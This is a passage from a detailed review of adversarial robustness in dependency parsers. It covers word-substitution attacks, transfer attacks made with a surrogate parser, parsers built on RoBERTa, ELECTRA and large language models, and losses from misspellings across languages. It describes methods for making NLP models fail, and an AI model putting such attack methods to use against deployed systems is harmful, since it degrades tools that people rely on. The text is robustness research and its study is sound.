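Disagreement is already 40.7% on unedited sentences. The generator raises it by 48 points and one-step substitution raises it by 27. These increases measure the attacks' effect better than the raw rates do.

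The figure also doesn't fit the paper's rule, which discards every sentence on which the references disagree. The biaffine parser's tree differed from the stack-pointer parser's on 34.2% of unedited sentences and from BiST's on 35.3%. Whenever the two references disagree, the biaffine parser must differ from at least one of them, so the rule also removes some of these differences. At these rates, it can't give more than 34.6%. A looser rule, which counts a sentence if the biaffine parser differs from either reference, could give 40.7%. If Han and colleagues used the looser rule throughout, the 89.0% may include sentences on which the references themselves disagreed.

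Counted by words, the references estimate the parser's errors well on ordinary text. They put the biaffine parser's error rate on unedited sentences at 4.6%, the same rate implied by its UAS of 95.42% against the gold trees. Their counts of wrong words are also close to the annotators' on the baseline's sentences, but about a third higher on the generator's. The real gap may be larger if seeing the references' trees influenced the annotators.

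Errors that the references share would explain this pattern. Suppose the generator writes "Casey ate pizza with pineapple". If both references attach "with pineapple" to "ate" and the victim correctly attaches it to "pizza", the generator is rewarded even though only the victim is right. Such cases may be rare in ordinary text, but training on this reward will tend to make the generator produce more of them. The reward can also miss a real error by the victim if both references make the same error.

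Han and colleagues tried to reduce shared errors by choosing accurate references with different designs, and a further experiment supports that choice. According to annotators, the generator caused errors in 18.3% of words with the mixed pair of references, 13.6% with two stack-pointer parsers, and 11.4% with two more biaffine parsers. But parsers with different designs can still share weaknesses, because all three learned from the same PTB sentences. Shared errors also matter beyond the attack, since Han and colleagues later retrained the victim on generated sentences with the references' trees as the correct answers.

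### Indirect evidence from semantic parsers

Semantic parsers turn a question into a database query or another logical form that a computer can execute. They don't produce a syntactic tree, so their failures are only indirect evidence about syntactic parsers. But they are easier to test with insertions and deletions than syntactic parsers are, because the correct output stays the same as long as the question's meaning does.

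In *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested three parsers on questions about geography, flights and jobs, inserting or deleting one function word, such as a preposition or article, at a random place in each question. On the flight questions, the Coarse2Fine parser's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.7% after insertions and from 83.1% to 73.2% after deletions. Deletions did more harm than insertions in seven of the nine combinations of parser and topic.

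Some of the deletion results are doubtful. On the geography questions, Huang and colleagues report that Coarse2Fine answered 85.7% correctly before the deletion and got 93.7% of those right afterwards. That implies an accuracy of at least 80% after the deletion, but they report 72.6%. Three other deletion results have the same problem. The team also didn't have people check these edits, because it assumed that function words rarely affect meaning. That assumption is risky for flight questions that depend on "from" and "to".

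One insertion turned "from toronto" into "from from toronto", and all three parsers gave a wrong logical form, though the intended query is still obvious. A syntactic parser would also have to find a head for the second "from", and annotators could reasonably disagree about which head is correct.

Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, ran a similar test on Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code. They generated 20 edited versions of each question, kept the ten most similar to the original, and had people choose the best one. With no worked examples in its prompt, Codex answered 57.1% of the original geography questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.5% when two words were missing, and to 38.5% when a language model had inserted two likely words.

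Here insertions did more harm than deletions, while the earlier study usually found the opposite. The choice of words probably explains much of the difference. Zhuo and colleagues note that their deletions often removed words like "the" and "a", while their insertions weren't limited to function words and could add new content to the question. The results therefore don't support a general ranking of insertions and deletions, even for semantic parsers. Neither study searched for the edit that would harm a particular parser most.

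### The missing direct test

No published attack appears to have searched for harmful insertions or deletions against a syntactic parser under a fixed edit budget. A first version would take little work. A program could use gold trees to find adjectives and adverbs that modify another word and have no dependents, delete each in turn, and check whether the parser gives any remaining word a different head. People would still need to check a sample, but the test wouldn't need reference parsers, because the remaining words should keep their gold heads.

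If the 2,416 PTB test sentences averaged 20 words, testing every single-word deletion would take about 48,000 parser runs, or less than a minute at 1,000 sentences a second. Testing each of 50 adverbs before the main verb of every sentence would take about two minutes.

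## Which parsers fail, and why

An overall success rate does not show which words the attacker replaced, what kind of parser made the errors, or how far the errors were from the edit. Zheng et al. and Wang et al. ran further experiments that separate some of these factors.

### Word class

Zheng and colleagues repeated their attacks while allowing replacements in only one word class at a time. The table shows the results for the word-only biaffine parser. (Adding POS tags to the parser's input lowered every success rate but left the order unchanged.)

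| Words replaced | Black-box success | Fall in UAS | White-box success | Fall in UAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 23% | 1.89 | 37% | 4.48 |
| Nouns | 24% | 2.00 | 65% | 10.53 |
| Adverbs | 37% | 3.13 | 40% | 4.09 |
| Verbs | 48% | 7.42 | 73% | 13.36 |
| Prepositions | 67% | 11.10 | 87% | 15.58 |

Replacing verbs does more damage in both attacks than replacing any other word class except prepositions. A verb largely determines which dependents a clause can have, so a new verb can shift the scores of many arcs at once. A new verb is also more likely than a new adjective to change the correct tree, as when "called" replaces "gave". Some of the successful verb edits may therefore be invalid, but the annotators' validity check wasn't broken down by word class, so the number is unknown.

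The white-box attack succeeds on 65% of sentences when it replaces nouns, although the black-box results make nouns look almost harmless. If both attacks had the same budget, the black-box search missed a harmful noun swap in at least 41 of every 100 sentences. News sentences usually contain several nouns, so it matters which ones an attack replaces. Adverbs are rarer, which may be why the two attacks' success rates differ by only three percentage points for adverbs.

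The verb results also expose a weakness in the black-box search. Replacing only verbs lowered UAS by 7.42 points, while the same attack at its largest budget lowered it by 6.83 points when it could also replace nouns, adjectives and adverbs. The less restricted attack could have made the same verb swaps, but it ranked less damaging positions higher. Zheng and colleagues don't give the budget for the word-class experiment, so this comparison assumes it was at most 15%.

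Preposition replacements have the highest success rates but are the hardest to justify as valid edits. The main attacks exclude them, so the human validity checks, which covered only the main attacks, didn't test them. A new preposition often changes what its phrase modifies. The success rule partly accounts for this because, in the PTB conversion, the arc that moves is connected to the preposition and isn't counted. But the fall in UAS does include that arc, so part of the 11.10-point drop may come from correct parses of sentences whose structure has changed.

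The success rule can count a correct parse as a failure when the tag covers more than prepositions. The PTB tag IN covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions such as "after" and "that". Suppose an attack changes "She dropped the claim after the judge lied" to "She dropped the claim that the judge lied". Both sentences are fluent and have the same tags, but "lied" depends on "dropped" in the first and on "claim" in the second. This arc doesn't touch the edited word, so a parser that parsed the new sentence correctly would still count as fooled. If Zheng and colleagues selected words by this tag alone, the 67% could include such cases.

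They explain the differences between classes by noting that most errors occur in structures that are hard to attach anyway. This would mean the replaced word matters less than the ambiguity around it. Researchers could test this by comparing verb and noun swaps in sentences where the parser's original margins were equally large.

### Words missing from the training data

A parser may also fail because the substitute word is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar words. An out-of-vocabulary word has no vector of its own, so the parser treats it as unknown. An out-of-training word did not appear in the parser's training sentences, though it may still have a vector learned from other text.

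The attacks targeted biaffine parsers that used GloVe, a collection of fixed word vectors, with a vocabulary of either 50,000 or 400,000 words. A third run kept the larger vocabulary but barred every substitute absent from the parser's training set. The word counts below compare the replaced words to their substitutes.

| Setting | Out of vocabulary: replaced / substitutes | Out of training: replaced / substitutes | LAS after | Success |
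|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 words | 2 / 972 | 24 / 1,285 | 83.73 | 59.5% |
| 400,000 words | 0 / 2 | 15 / 906 | 85.09 | 55.3% |
| 400,000 words, familiar substitutes only | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 87.26 | 45.5% |

The attack almost always replaced familiar words, often with unfamiliar ones. Giving the parser a larger vocabulary lowered the success rate by 4.2 points, and barring replacement words that were not in the training data lowered it by another 9.8 points.

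The ban also leaves the attacker with fewer candidates, which could explain part of the second fall. The attacker starts with only about three per word, so losing any of them could weaken the attack. A fair control would remove the same number of familiar candidates at random and measure how far success falls. Without that control, 9.8 points is probably an overestimate of the effect of unfamiliarity itself.

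Even with the ban, the attack kept 82% of its original success rate (45.5 versus 55.3). Familiar words in unfamiliar combinations evidently cause many errors. Kasai and Frank's random replacements, which were also common words, support this.

Nonsense words could help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of misleading associations. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes how to put nonsense words with suitable endings into UD sentences, matching their fine-grained POS tags. A nonsense word is unfamiliar but doesn't have the associations of a particular real word. If a parser made more errors with rare real words than with nonsense words in the same positions, misleading associations would be a better explanation than unfamiliarity.

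Parsers may also fail on unexpected words, since even a familiar word can be surprising in context. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with probes, which are small models trained to read syntax from a language model's internal vectors. Probe accuracy depended mainly on how far apart two words were and how deep they were in the syntax tree. Word predictability made little or no difference. However, the results were averaged over ordinary sentences, which can hide the effect of the few surprising words an attacker would look for.

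### Word vectors

Wang and colleagues attacked versions of both parser families that took one of four types of word vector as their only input. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence. ELMo builds a word's vector from its characters and context. RoBERTa and ELECTRA also use context, but split rare words into smaller pieces.

| Word vectors | Biaffine LAS, before → after | Success | Stack-pointer LAS, before → after | Success |
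|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 93.49 → 85.09 | 55.3% | 93.05 → 84.64 | 52.6% |
| ELECTRA | 95.38 → 87.79 | 50.6% | 95.19 → 87.47 | 50.3% |
| ELMo | 94.51 → 87.67 | 47.5% | 93.77 → 86.49 | 46.8% |
| RoBERTa | 95.41 → 89.42 | 46.1% | 95.20 → 88.84 | 45.1% |

RoBERTa has the best scores in every column. Its lead over GloVe in success rate is too large to be sampling error, but its lead over ELMo is small enough that it could be. Wang and colleagues also attacked two more copies of each parser, trained from different random seeds, and describe the results as stable.

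The biaffine parser makes fewer errors under attack with RoBERTa than with GloVe, but its errors increase by about the same proportion, so whether RoBERTa makes it more robust depends on which measure is used. The share of words with a wrong head or label rises from 4.59% to 10.58% with RoBERTa and from 6.51% to 14.91% with GloVe, a factor of about 2.3 in both cases. With ELECTRA, the factor is 2.6.

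ELECTRA's result is odd because its accuracy on unedited text matches RoBERTa's. Wang and colleagues suggest that its training is responsible. ELECTRA is trained to detect which words in a text have been replaced, so an attacker's substitute may produce vectors that mark it as a replacement. The parser's training wouldn't have included such vectors. This explanation is plausible but untested. Running ELECTRA's own detector on the edited sentences would show whether it flags successful substitutes more often than failed ones.

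Part of GloVe's disadvantage may come from unfamiliar words. When the attacker could use only words from the training set, the attack's success rate against the GloVe parser fell to 45.5% and the parser's loss of LAS fell to 6.2 points. The RoBERTa parser's figures were similar without this restriction (46.1% and 6.0 points). Testing RoBERTa with the same restriction would show whether the two parsers remain close when neither faces new words.

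Building word vectors from characters didn't reliably protect the biaffine parser, even though it leaves the parser with no unknown words in the usual sense. Zheng and colleagues attacked a character-based and a word-based version at the 15% budget. The white-box attack succeeded on 64% of sentences for the character-based version and 77% for the word-based version, but the black-box attack succeeded on 60% and 51%, respectively.

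La Malfa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about context-dependent vectors. They trained probes on GloVe, Word2Vec (another set of fixed vectors), BERT and RoBERTa, then tested them on sentences edited with WordNet synonyms. Replacing two words reduced the share of arcs that the probes found, ignoring direction, by 24 percentage points for GloVe, 11 for Word2Vec and, depending on the layer, 16 to 28 for BERT. The results varied too much between the six treebanks to support a firm ranking.

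Wang and colleagues adjusted their language models (RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ELMo) while training the parser, whereas La Malfa and colleagues left theirs unchanged and trained only the probe. A probe's failure may therefore be weak evidence that a full parser would fail. La Malfa and colleagues preferred edits that least changed the tree produced by Stanza, a full parser. These edits still badly disrupted the probes, so an edit that breaks a probe can leave a full parser's output almost intact.

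### Parser families

The results offer little evidence that transition-based parsers are easier to attack, even though an early mistake can affect their later decisions. Wang and colleagues write that their attack succeeded slightly more often against the stack-pointer parser, but the success rates they report are lower for that parser with all four types of vector. The differences range from 0.3 to 2.7 points, and most could be due to chance.

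The stack-pointer parser lost slightly more LAS with every type of vector, by at most 0.4 points, even though fewer of its sentences failed. This would be expected if one error sometimes led to others, but gaps this small are weak evidence. Preliminary tests by Wang and colleagues also count against this explanation. Beam search, which lets a transition-based parser keep several partial trees open and recover from a bad early choice, had no obvious effect on robustness. Neither did features that score two related arcs together.

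Han and colleagues also attacked both parsers, but their results can't show which family is weaker because they used a different pair of reference parsers for each victim parser.

The choice of vectors mattered more than the choice between these two parser families. Both parsers encode the entire sentence before attaching any word, which may explain why they behave similarly. Older transition-based parsers that use only local information could respond differently to the same edits.

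### Errors in another phrase

The phrase-level attack of Zheng and colleagues edits up to three words in one phrase to cause an error inside another, to test how far the effect of an edit can reach. An error in attaching the target phrase to the rest of the sentence doesn't count, since that arc leads out of the phrase.

The table gives success rates for the word-based parser, with and without a gap between the two phrases.

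| | No gap required | At least one word between them |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable sentences | 1,420 | 1,340 |
| Black-box success | 34.73% | 21.72% |
| White-box success | 40.06% | 28.66% |

At the white-box rates, the attack succeeded on about 569 sentences without the gap requirement and 384 with it. Only 80 sentences were excluded for lacking a suitable pair with a gap, so in at least 105 of the others, the attack succeeded only on adjacent phrases. Nearby edits are more dangerous, but more than a quarter of the remaining sentences had an error that crossed a gap.

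The experiment shows that errors can appear in a separate phrase, but not how quickly the effect weakens with distance. It counts a single word as a gap and doesn't report how success changes at gaps of five or ten words.

Zheng and colleagues let this attack use any word in the vocabulary. They argue that a small phrase is fairly independent, so a robust parser should analyse it correctly even if another part of the sentence is faulty. This is a reasonable test of how well a parser keeps a fault in one part of a sentence from affecting its analysis of another, but the rates don't apply to fluent sentences.

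The stated purpose of the distant edit is to find cascading errors, in which one wrong arc leads to another. In the biaffine parser, however, a distant edit can cause errors elsewhere without causing any near the edited words, because it changes arc scores throughout the sentence. An arc that scored only slightly higher than its rival can then score lower.

The stock-index example fits this account. The target phrase is "to lock in a price difference", where "difference" should depend on "lock". After the opening phrase is edited, the parser attaches "difference" to "in" instead. A reader could briefly make the same mistake by taking "in a price difference" as a prepositional phrase. The parser may therefore have been close to making this error before the edit. Researchers could test whether other wrong arcs caused the error by forcing the parser to give the edited phrase its correct arcs.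 If the error remained, other wrong arcs didn't cause it.

### Transfer between parsers

If parsers failed on edited sentences because those sentences were intrinsically hard, the same sentences should fool most parsers. Wang and colleagues tested this by running other parsers on the sentences from an attack on one parser. The table shows the attack success rates for sentences edited to fool the biaffine parser.

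| Vectors in the attacked parser | Same parser | New random seed | Stack-pointer parser | Biaffine parser with other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 55.3% | 45.0% | 40.3% | 25.2–27.7% |
| ELMo | 47.5% | 36.3% | 35.6% | 27.2–29.6% |
| ELECTRA | 50.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% | 27.1–29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 46.1% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 25.5–29.8% |

The success rate of the edits falls by 6 to 16 points on a parser that has the same design and training data as the attacked one but a new random seed, which changes only chance features of training such as the starting values of the parameters. Many failures therefore depend on these chance features. Changing the word vectors has a much larger effect, cutting the rate roughly in half for GloVe.

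Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial sentences transfer best across seeds and worst across vectors. ELECTRA is an exception to the first part, because sentences edited to attack the biaffine parser with ELECTRA vectors fooled the stack-pointer parser more often than they fooled a second copy of the biaffine parser. When the stack-pointer parser is attacked, the order holds for all four types of vector, with transfer rates of 35.3% to 41.1% across seeds, 33.7% to 40.8% across parser families and 23.7% to 29.9% across vectors.

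Some of the successes that transfer may be invalid edits, meaning edits that change the sentence's correct tree. Any parser that returns the new tree will lose accuracy against the old one, whatever its design. Annotators judged that 15% of the sentences from this attack had changed structure. If the same share applied here, invalid edits could account for up to 15 points of the cross-vector transfer rate of about 27%. Random edits would be a useful baseline, because some would also lower a second parser's accuracy by chance.

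An attacker with no access to the victim parser can still use transfer, by training a similar parser, attacking that one, and submitting the resulting sentences to the victim. By these figures, 34% to 45% of the sentences would succeed if the attacker guessed the victim's vectors correctly, and about a quarter otherwise. Even at the lower rate, a document of 20 edited sentences would yield about five damaged parses, though the attacker couldn't tell which five. All the parsers in this test learned from the same PTB sentences, so a victim trained on different text might be harder to fool.

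Imperfect transfer also means that reusing published adversarial sentences as a test set can make a new parser look more robust than it is. Retraining the GloVe parser with another seed lowers the success rate of the existing sentences from 55.3% to 45.0%, but a fresh attack on the retrained parser should succeed about as often as the original attack did.

### Parsers built on large language models

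The attacked parsers are no longer the most accurate on every treebank. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, fine-tuned large language models to output a dependency tree as a table with one row per word. The model outputs the POS tags first, then adds the heads, then the labels. On an English UD treebank of web text, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters reached 95.5% UAS and 94.1% LAS, compared with 93.4% and 91.5% for UDPipe 2.0, a conventional parser.

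Working in three steps instead of writing everything at once raised GPT-4o mini's UAS from 93.3% to 95.1%. But the intermediate steps may also give an attacker another way to cause errors, because a wrong POS tag written in the first step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the heads.

A model may also score highly because it saw the test trees during its original training. Matsuda and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none for heads and labels, though they suspect some earlier exposure to the POS tags. Substitution tests could add evidence, since a model that had memorised a sentence's tree would lose part of that advantage when a word changed.

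Kim and Ko (2025) take another newer approach in *Dependency Parsing with the Structuralized Prompt Template*. They insert blank slots for the head and label beside every word, and a pre-trained model fills them all in at once. Their parser reached 96.95% UAS on the PTB, against 95.74% for the original biaffine parser. The biaffine design remains competitive when it has better word vectors. In *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP*, Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) found that it averaged 89.85% LAS over ten treebanks, ahead of the best parser that treats the task as tagging (87.70%). The older attacks therefore still target a type of parser that people have reason to use.

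A language model that writes out its parse tree can leave out a word, add one, or write a set of heads that forms a cycle. The biaffine parser can't make these errors because it considers only proper trees. In Matsuda and colleagues' preliminary test, GPT-4o mini reproduced 98.5% of the words when it worked in one step and 99.6% when it worked in three. Their final English models left out very few words. Cycles were rare, with three cases from Qwen2.5, and no output had more than one root. On some long Arabic sentences, the model reached the length limit before finishing the tree.

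Models given only instructions, without fine-tuning, produce more malformed trees. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026) tested two such models on 2,077 sentences. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss always followed the required file format, but 60 of its outputs (2.9%) were not proper trees. Only five of these had no root or several roots, so at least 55 had some other fault, such as a missing word, an impossible head or a cycle. Qwen produced the same number of proper trees, 2,017. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised that number for Qwen but not always for gpt-oss.

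The choice of examples can matter far more for accuracy. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026), one randomly chosen example raised Qwen3's LAS by 17.4 points, and the best set of examples raised test scores by 9.9 to 46.9 points, depending on the model. Some systems choose examples that resemble the input sentence. If they measure resemblance by meaning, changing one word could change which examples they retrieve, and that alone could change the tree. Choosing examples by POS tags should be safer against swaps that preserve the tags.

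Published scores for prompted models vary so widely that the test method must explain some of the difference. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a UAS of 12.4% for GPT-4o without examples, while Matsuda and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 95.2% on English web text. Fine-tuning and different test sentences probably account for much of the gap, but scoring can also go wrong. In a Swedish example from *Language Complexity Measurement as a Noisy Zero-Shot Proxy for Evaluating LLM Performance* (2025), o1-mini split a quoted word into three tokens where the treebank has one. This changes the number of every later word, so a program that compares head numbers would mark correct arcs as wrong.

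As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of adversarial word edits against a language-model parser. The nearest work covers other tasks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), for example, replaces words with synonyms or rearranges sentences in tests of knowledge and reading comprehension. A changed answer to a reading question doesn't show whether the model would have parsed the text correctly.

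We can't infer from the 2020 and 2021 rates how a language-model parser would handle these edits. Attack transfer already falls sharply between biaffine parsers with different word vectors, and a language-model parser also differs in its training data and in how it produces a tree. Its much larger training text should make fewer words unfamiliar, which might help it, but one changed word could disrupt the format of the whole output. The existing results don't show which effect is larger.

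A first test could reuse the edited PTB sentences from 2021. It would need one model call for each of the 2,416 original sentences, one for each edited version, and repeated calls on unedited sentences to measure how often the output changes by chance. Malformed trees would need to be counted separately, since a missing word is a different kind of failure from a wrong head. The result would probably understate what a direct attack could do, because edits are less effective on parsers they weren't designed to attack. The black-box search of Zheng and colleagues would take up to 162 calls for a 20-word sentence, or up to about 390,000 calls for 2,416 sentences of that length.

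## Differences across languages and treebanks

Success rates on English news text don't show how well a parser for Polish or Turkish would withstand the same search. Evidence on other languages comes from experiments that changed words at random or from a fixed list, so it mostly shows how much a typical edit harms parsing. One of these experiments tried 50 replacements for the same word, which also gives a rough idea of the worst case.

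### Misspelled words in 14 treebanks

In *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares tested parsers on misspelled text from 14 UD treebanks, one per language. Eight of the languages are Indo-European (Afrikaans, English, German, Irish, Lithuanian, Polish, Spanish and Swedish). The others are Basque, Finnish, Hungarian, Indonesian, Maltese and Turkish. All 14 use the Latin alphabet.

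A program picked content words at random and made one change to each. It dropped a letter, added one, swapped two neighbouring letters, or replaced a letter with one next to it on that language's keyboard. The result is usually not a word, but it can be, as when "planned" becomes "panned". The program left function words alone because a single wrong letter can make a short word unrecognisable.

The study compared the biaffine parser with a transition-based parser, which picks a head for each word from left to right, and a sequence labelling parser, which gives each word one label and rebuilds the tree from the labels. All three represent each word with one vector for the whole word and another built from its letters. Training randomly hid some of the letter information, which offers some protection against typing errors, but the parsers never trained on the misspellings themselves.

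The biaffine parser's average LAS fell from 79.35 to 78.59 when 10% of the content words were misspelled, and to 70.59 when all of them were. The decline is nearly linear, since misspelling each additional 10% of the words lowers LAS by 0.76 to 1.01 points. On average, then, misspellings do little more damage together than separately.

If about half of all words are content words, the parser makes roughly one new error for every six words misspelled. An attacker would search for the one word in six that causes an error. On English news, the white-box attack of Zheng and colleagues changed at most 5% of the words, about as many as the lightest level of misspelling here, and lowered the parser's UAS by 7.7 points. The languages, parsers and kinds of edit all differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much damage such a search adds.

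### Losses from different starting points

Every treebank counts equally in these averages, whatever its size. The averages don't show which languages the edits affect most. The first fall of 0.76 points could mean that LAS dropped by 0.76 in every language, or by 10.6 in one language and not at all in the other 13.

How a study expresses the loss also matters. The table shows the word-only version of each parser before any misspelling and after the program misspelled every content word.

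| Parser | LAS before | LAS after | Fall in points | Share of correct arcs lost | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition-based | 75.66 | 67.04 | 8.62 | 11.4% | 35% |
| Biaffine | 79.35 | 70.59 | 8.76 | 11.0% | 42% |
| Sequence labelling | 68.29 | 52.92 | 15.37 | 22.5% | 48% |

The sequence labelling parser does worst on every measure. The order of the other two depends on the measure, because the biaffine parser loses a slightly smaller share of its correct arcs but its errors grow faster.

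Starting scores differ much more between languages. Suppose an attack lowers LAS from 90 to 85 in one language and from 60 to 55 in another. Both lose five points, but which language looks more fragile depends on the measure. Errors rise by 50% in the first and 12.5% in the second, while the share of correct arcs lost is 5.6% in the first and 8.3% in the second.

In *The Fragility of Multi-Treebank Parsing Evaluation*, Alonso-Alonso, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2022) prefer relative changes in errors for comparing parsers, because a one-point gain is much harder on an easy treebank. They calculate the change for each treebank before averaging, and this order affects the result. If LAS falls from 98 to 96 in one treebank and from 60 to 50 in another, errors grow by 100% and 25%, an average of 62.5%. If the scores are averaged first, LAS falls from 79 to 73 and errors grow by only 29%. Error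 growth can also exaggerate tiny losses when a parser is nearly perfect, so a comparison of languages needs the fall in points as well.

### Why POS tags help in one test and hurt in another

Many parsers read a POS tag with each word. In the word-class experiments of Zheng and colleagues, adding tags to the parser's input lowered the success rate of every attack. But Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares found that tags made the biaffine and transition-based parsers deteriorate faster. The difference is explained by what happened to the tags in each study.

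The substitution attacks kept each word's tag, so a parser that used both words and tags still had one reliable input. Misspellings can change the tag as well, because the tagger also takes the misspelled word as input. When every content word was misspelled, the tagger's accuracy on UD's universal tags fell from 89.8% to 77.3%, so the parser often received a wrong tag along with the misspelled word.

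Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares separated these effects by running the tagger on the clean text and giving its tags to a parser that read the misspelled text. The table shows average LAS for the biaffine parser.

| Parser's input | No misspellings | All content words misspelled, tags from misspelled text | All content words misspelled, tags from clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 79.35 | 70.59 | 70.59 |
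| Words and universal tags | 77.44 | 59.23 | 72.45 |
| Words and language-specific tags | 78.38 | 61.14 | 74.35 |
| Words and morphological features | 77.28 | 58.13 | 72.15 |

With language-specific tags, LAS fell by 17.2 points when the tagger ran on the misspelled text but by only 4.0 when it ran on the clean text, so tagger errors account for about three-quarters of the loss. The clean-text condition resembles the substitution attacks, which change words but keep their tags, and in this condition the tags protected the parser as they did in English.

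Tags thus defend only against edits that preserve them, and an attacker outside an experiment has no reason to make only such edits. For example, adding one letter to "lose" gives "loose", which a tagger may well label as an adjective. The parser must then attach an adjective where the sentence needs a verb.

The parsers' training may exaggerate the harm. They learned from tags that human annotators had checked, so training did not teach them to discount wrong tags. Even on clean text, the biaffine parser scored 1 to 2 points lower with predicted tags than with words alone. A parser trained on a tagger's output, including its mistakes, might rely on tags less. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares considered and rejected this option because a tagger makes different mistakes on clean text than on misspelled text.

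They also conclude that tags make the sequence labelling parser more robust. Its LAS is higher with language-specific tags at every level of misspelling, but it falls by 16.0 points with the tags and 15.4 with words alone. The tags therefore raise the parser's accuracy without making it less sensitive to misspelling.

The rows of the table may not cover the same languages. The study lists no language-specific tags for Basque, Hungarian or Turkish and no morphological features for Maltese, and it doesn't explain how it handled these gaps when averaging. So changes along a row are safer to interpret than small differences between rows.

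### Swapped years in four languages

Kalpakchi and Boye (2021), in *Minor changes make a difference*, tested an edit that should rarely affect the parse. They took UD sentences that contain a four-digit number, usually a year, and replaced it with each of 50 numbers between 1100 and 2100. They used ready-made Stanza parsers for English, Swedish, Russian and Ukrainian, and counted a parse as correct only if every arc, label, POS tag and morphological feature matched the treebank.

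Average UAS and LAS changed by less than one point, but the results for individual sentences look different. The table covers sentences in each treebank's training set that the parser got entirely right with the original number.

| Language | Sentences | Sentences in which at least one new number caused an error | Average share of numbers that caused an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 | 4 (8%) | 2% |
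| Swedish | 76 | 24 (32%) | 10% |
| Russian | 360 | 19 (5%) | 2% |
| Ukrainian | 27 | 3 (11%) | 9% |

An attacker who can replace one number with any of 50 candidates would succeed on 8% of these English sentences, while a random swap would succeed on 2%. In Swedish, the rates are 32% and 10%. Kalpakchi and Boye's experiment therefore amounts to a small exhaustive attack in four languages, although they didn't present it as one.

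Swedish looks far more fragile than Russian, and the gap is too large to be chance. But the Swedish parser got 72% of its original sentences right and the other three parsers only about a quarter. A parser that gets a quarter of its sentences right has probably got the easiest quarter right, and those sentences should also be the hardest to break. The Swedish parser faced the test on many sentences that the Russian parser would have failed from the start. (The Swedish parser also split 17 edited sentences in two, and the counts may include some of these as errors.)

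In the three Ukrainian sentences that failed, an average of about 41 of the 50 new numbers caused an error, so the original number was one of the few that worked. The parser had probably seen these sentences in training and learned them with their original numbers. On Russian sentences from the development set, which parsers don't train on directly, at least one number caused an error in 9% of correctly parsed sentences (5 of 53), compared with 5% for the training sentences. The development sets for the other languages had only one or two correctly parsed sentences each.

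The effect of retraining also varied. Kalpakchi and Boye added to the training data 20 copies of each sentence, with different numbers in each copy. The share of edited sentences parsed correctly then rose from 24.1% to 99.6% on the English training set, but fell from 19.2% to 18.4% on the Russian development set.

The team also looked at sentences that the parser originally got wrong. Users can sometimes work around a mistake that the parser makes consistently. But the parser made different mistakes for different numbers in 41% of these sentences in English, 47% in Swedish, 31% in Ukrainian and 17% in Russian. It gave one English sentence ten different analyses. LAS may not reflect this instability, because switching from one wrong tree to another can leave the score unchanged.

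Even this edit isn't equally safe in every language. In Russian, the form of a noun after a quantity depends on the last digit, so "table" is *stol* after 1941, *stola* after 1942 and *stolov* after 1945. Changing the number can therefore leave the noun in the wrong form. Most of the numbers were probably years, which don't have this effect, but a program that looks for any four digits will also match quantities.

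### Old spellings and scanning errors in German

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether parsers trained on modern text could handle parliamentary records from the nineteenth century. They checked a sample of sentences by hand and found more serious problems in the German ones. In the earliest decades, 60–70% of the German sentences contained faults, compared with 20–30% of the English ones. Most faults in the German text came from old spellings, such as "daß" for "dass", and many others came from scanning software that misread letters, as in "geschloffen" for "geschlossen" (closed).

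They then added both kinds of fault to German UD test sentences. They replaced 23 modern words with old spellings wherever the words occurred, which changed 1,971 sentences. To simulate scanning errors, they replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the characters in one or two words per sentence with random characters, making 2,000 test sentences for each of the six combinations.

The biaffine parser was the most stable of the six parsers under both old spellings and scanning damage. CoreNLP, an older parser that most studies of language change had used, did worst on old spellings. Stanza and the stack-pointer parser did better than CoreNLP at lower levels of scanning damage, but the heaviest damage hurt all three about equally.

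The size of the losses is less clear. Chen and colleagues report losses of under 0.07 percentage points of LAS for old spellings and about 0.12 for the heaviest scanning damage, and call them minor. If the figures are percentage points, 0.12 is one new error in more than 800 words. In 20-word sentences with two ruined words each, that would be one error for every 80 or so ruined words, while the 14-treebank study found about one for every six words with a single wrong letter. The figures may instead be on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case the heaviest damage lowered LAS by up to 12 points, a loss that would matter to a historian. The ranking of the parsers is the same on either scale.

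Chen and colleagues also scored the parsers on 163 real sentences from the German parliament, and all six did better there than on UD text. This is weak evidence of how the parsers handle noise, because the team cleaned up the sentences before parsing them. The annotators also corrected a parser's output instead of annotating from scratch, which may have made them more likely to accept its analyses.

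The hand check shows that languages differ in how often words are misspelled, which is separate from how much accuracy a parser loses on each misspelled word. Even if two parsers lost the same accuracy per misspelled word, the German one would make more errors on old text because more of the German words are misspelled.

### What could make languages differ

Agreement between words limits what an attacker can change. In the German sentence "Den Mann beißt der Hund" (the dog bites the man), the articles show that the dog is the subject although it comes last. Replacing "Hund" with "Katze" (cat) gives "Den Mann beißt der Katze", which is ungrammatical because "Katze" is feminine and needs "die". This swap therefore takes two edits in German but one in English. Under the same edit budget, an attacker has fewer valid sentences to choose from in German.

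If the attacker also replaces the man with a woman, the sentence becomes "Die Frau beißt die Katze". The articles no longer show who bites whom, and most readers would take the woman as the subject. The correct tree has changed, although every word has kept its part of speech. English does not have this problem because word order marks the subject.

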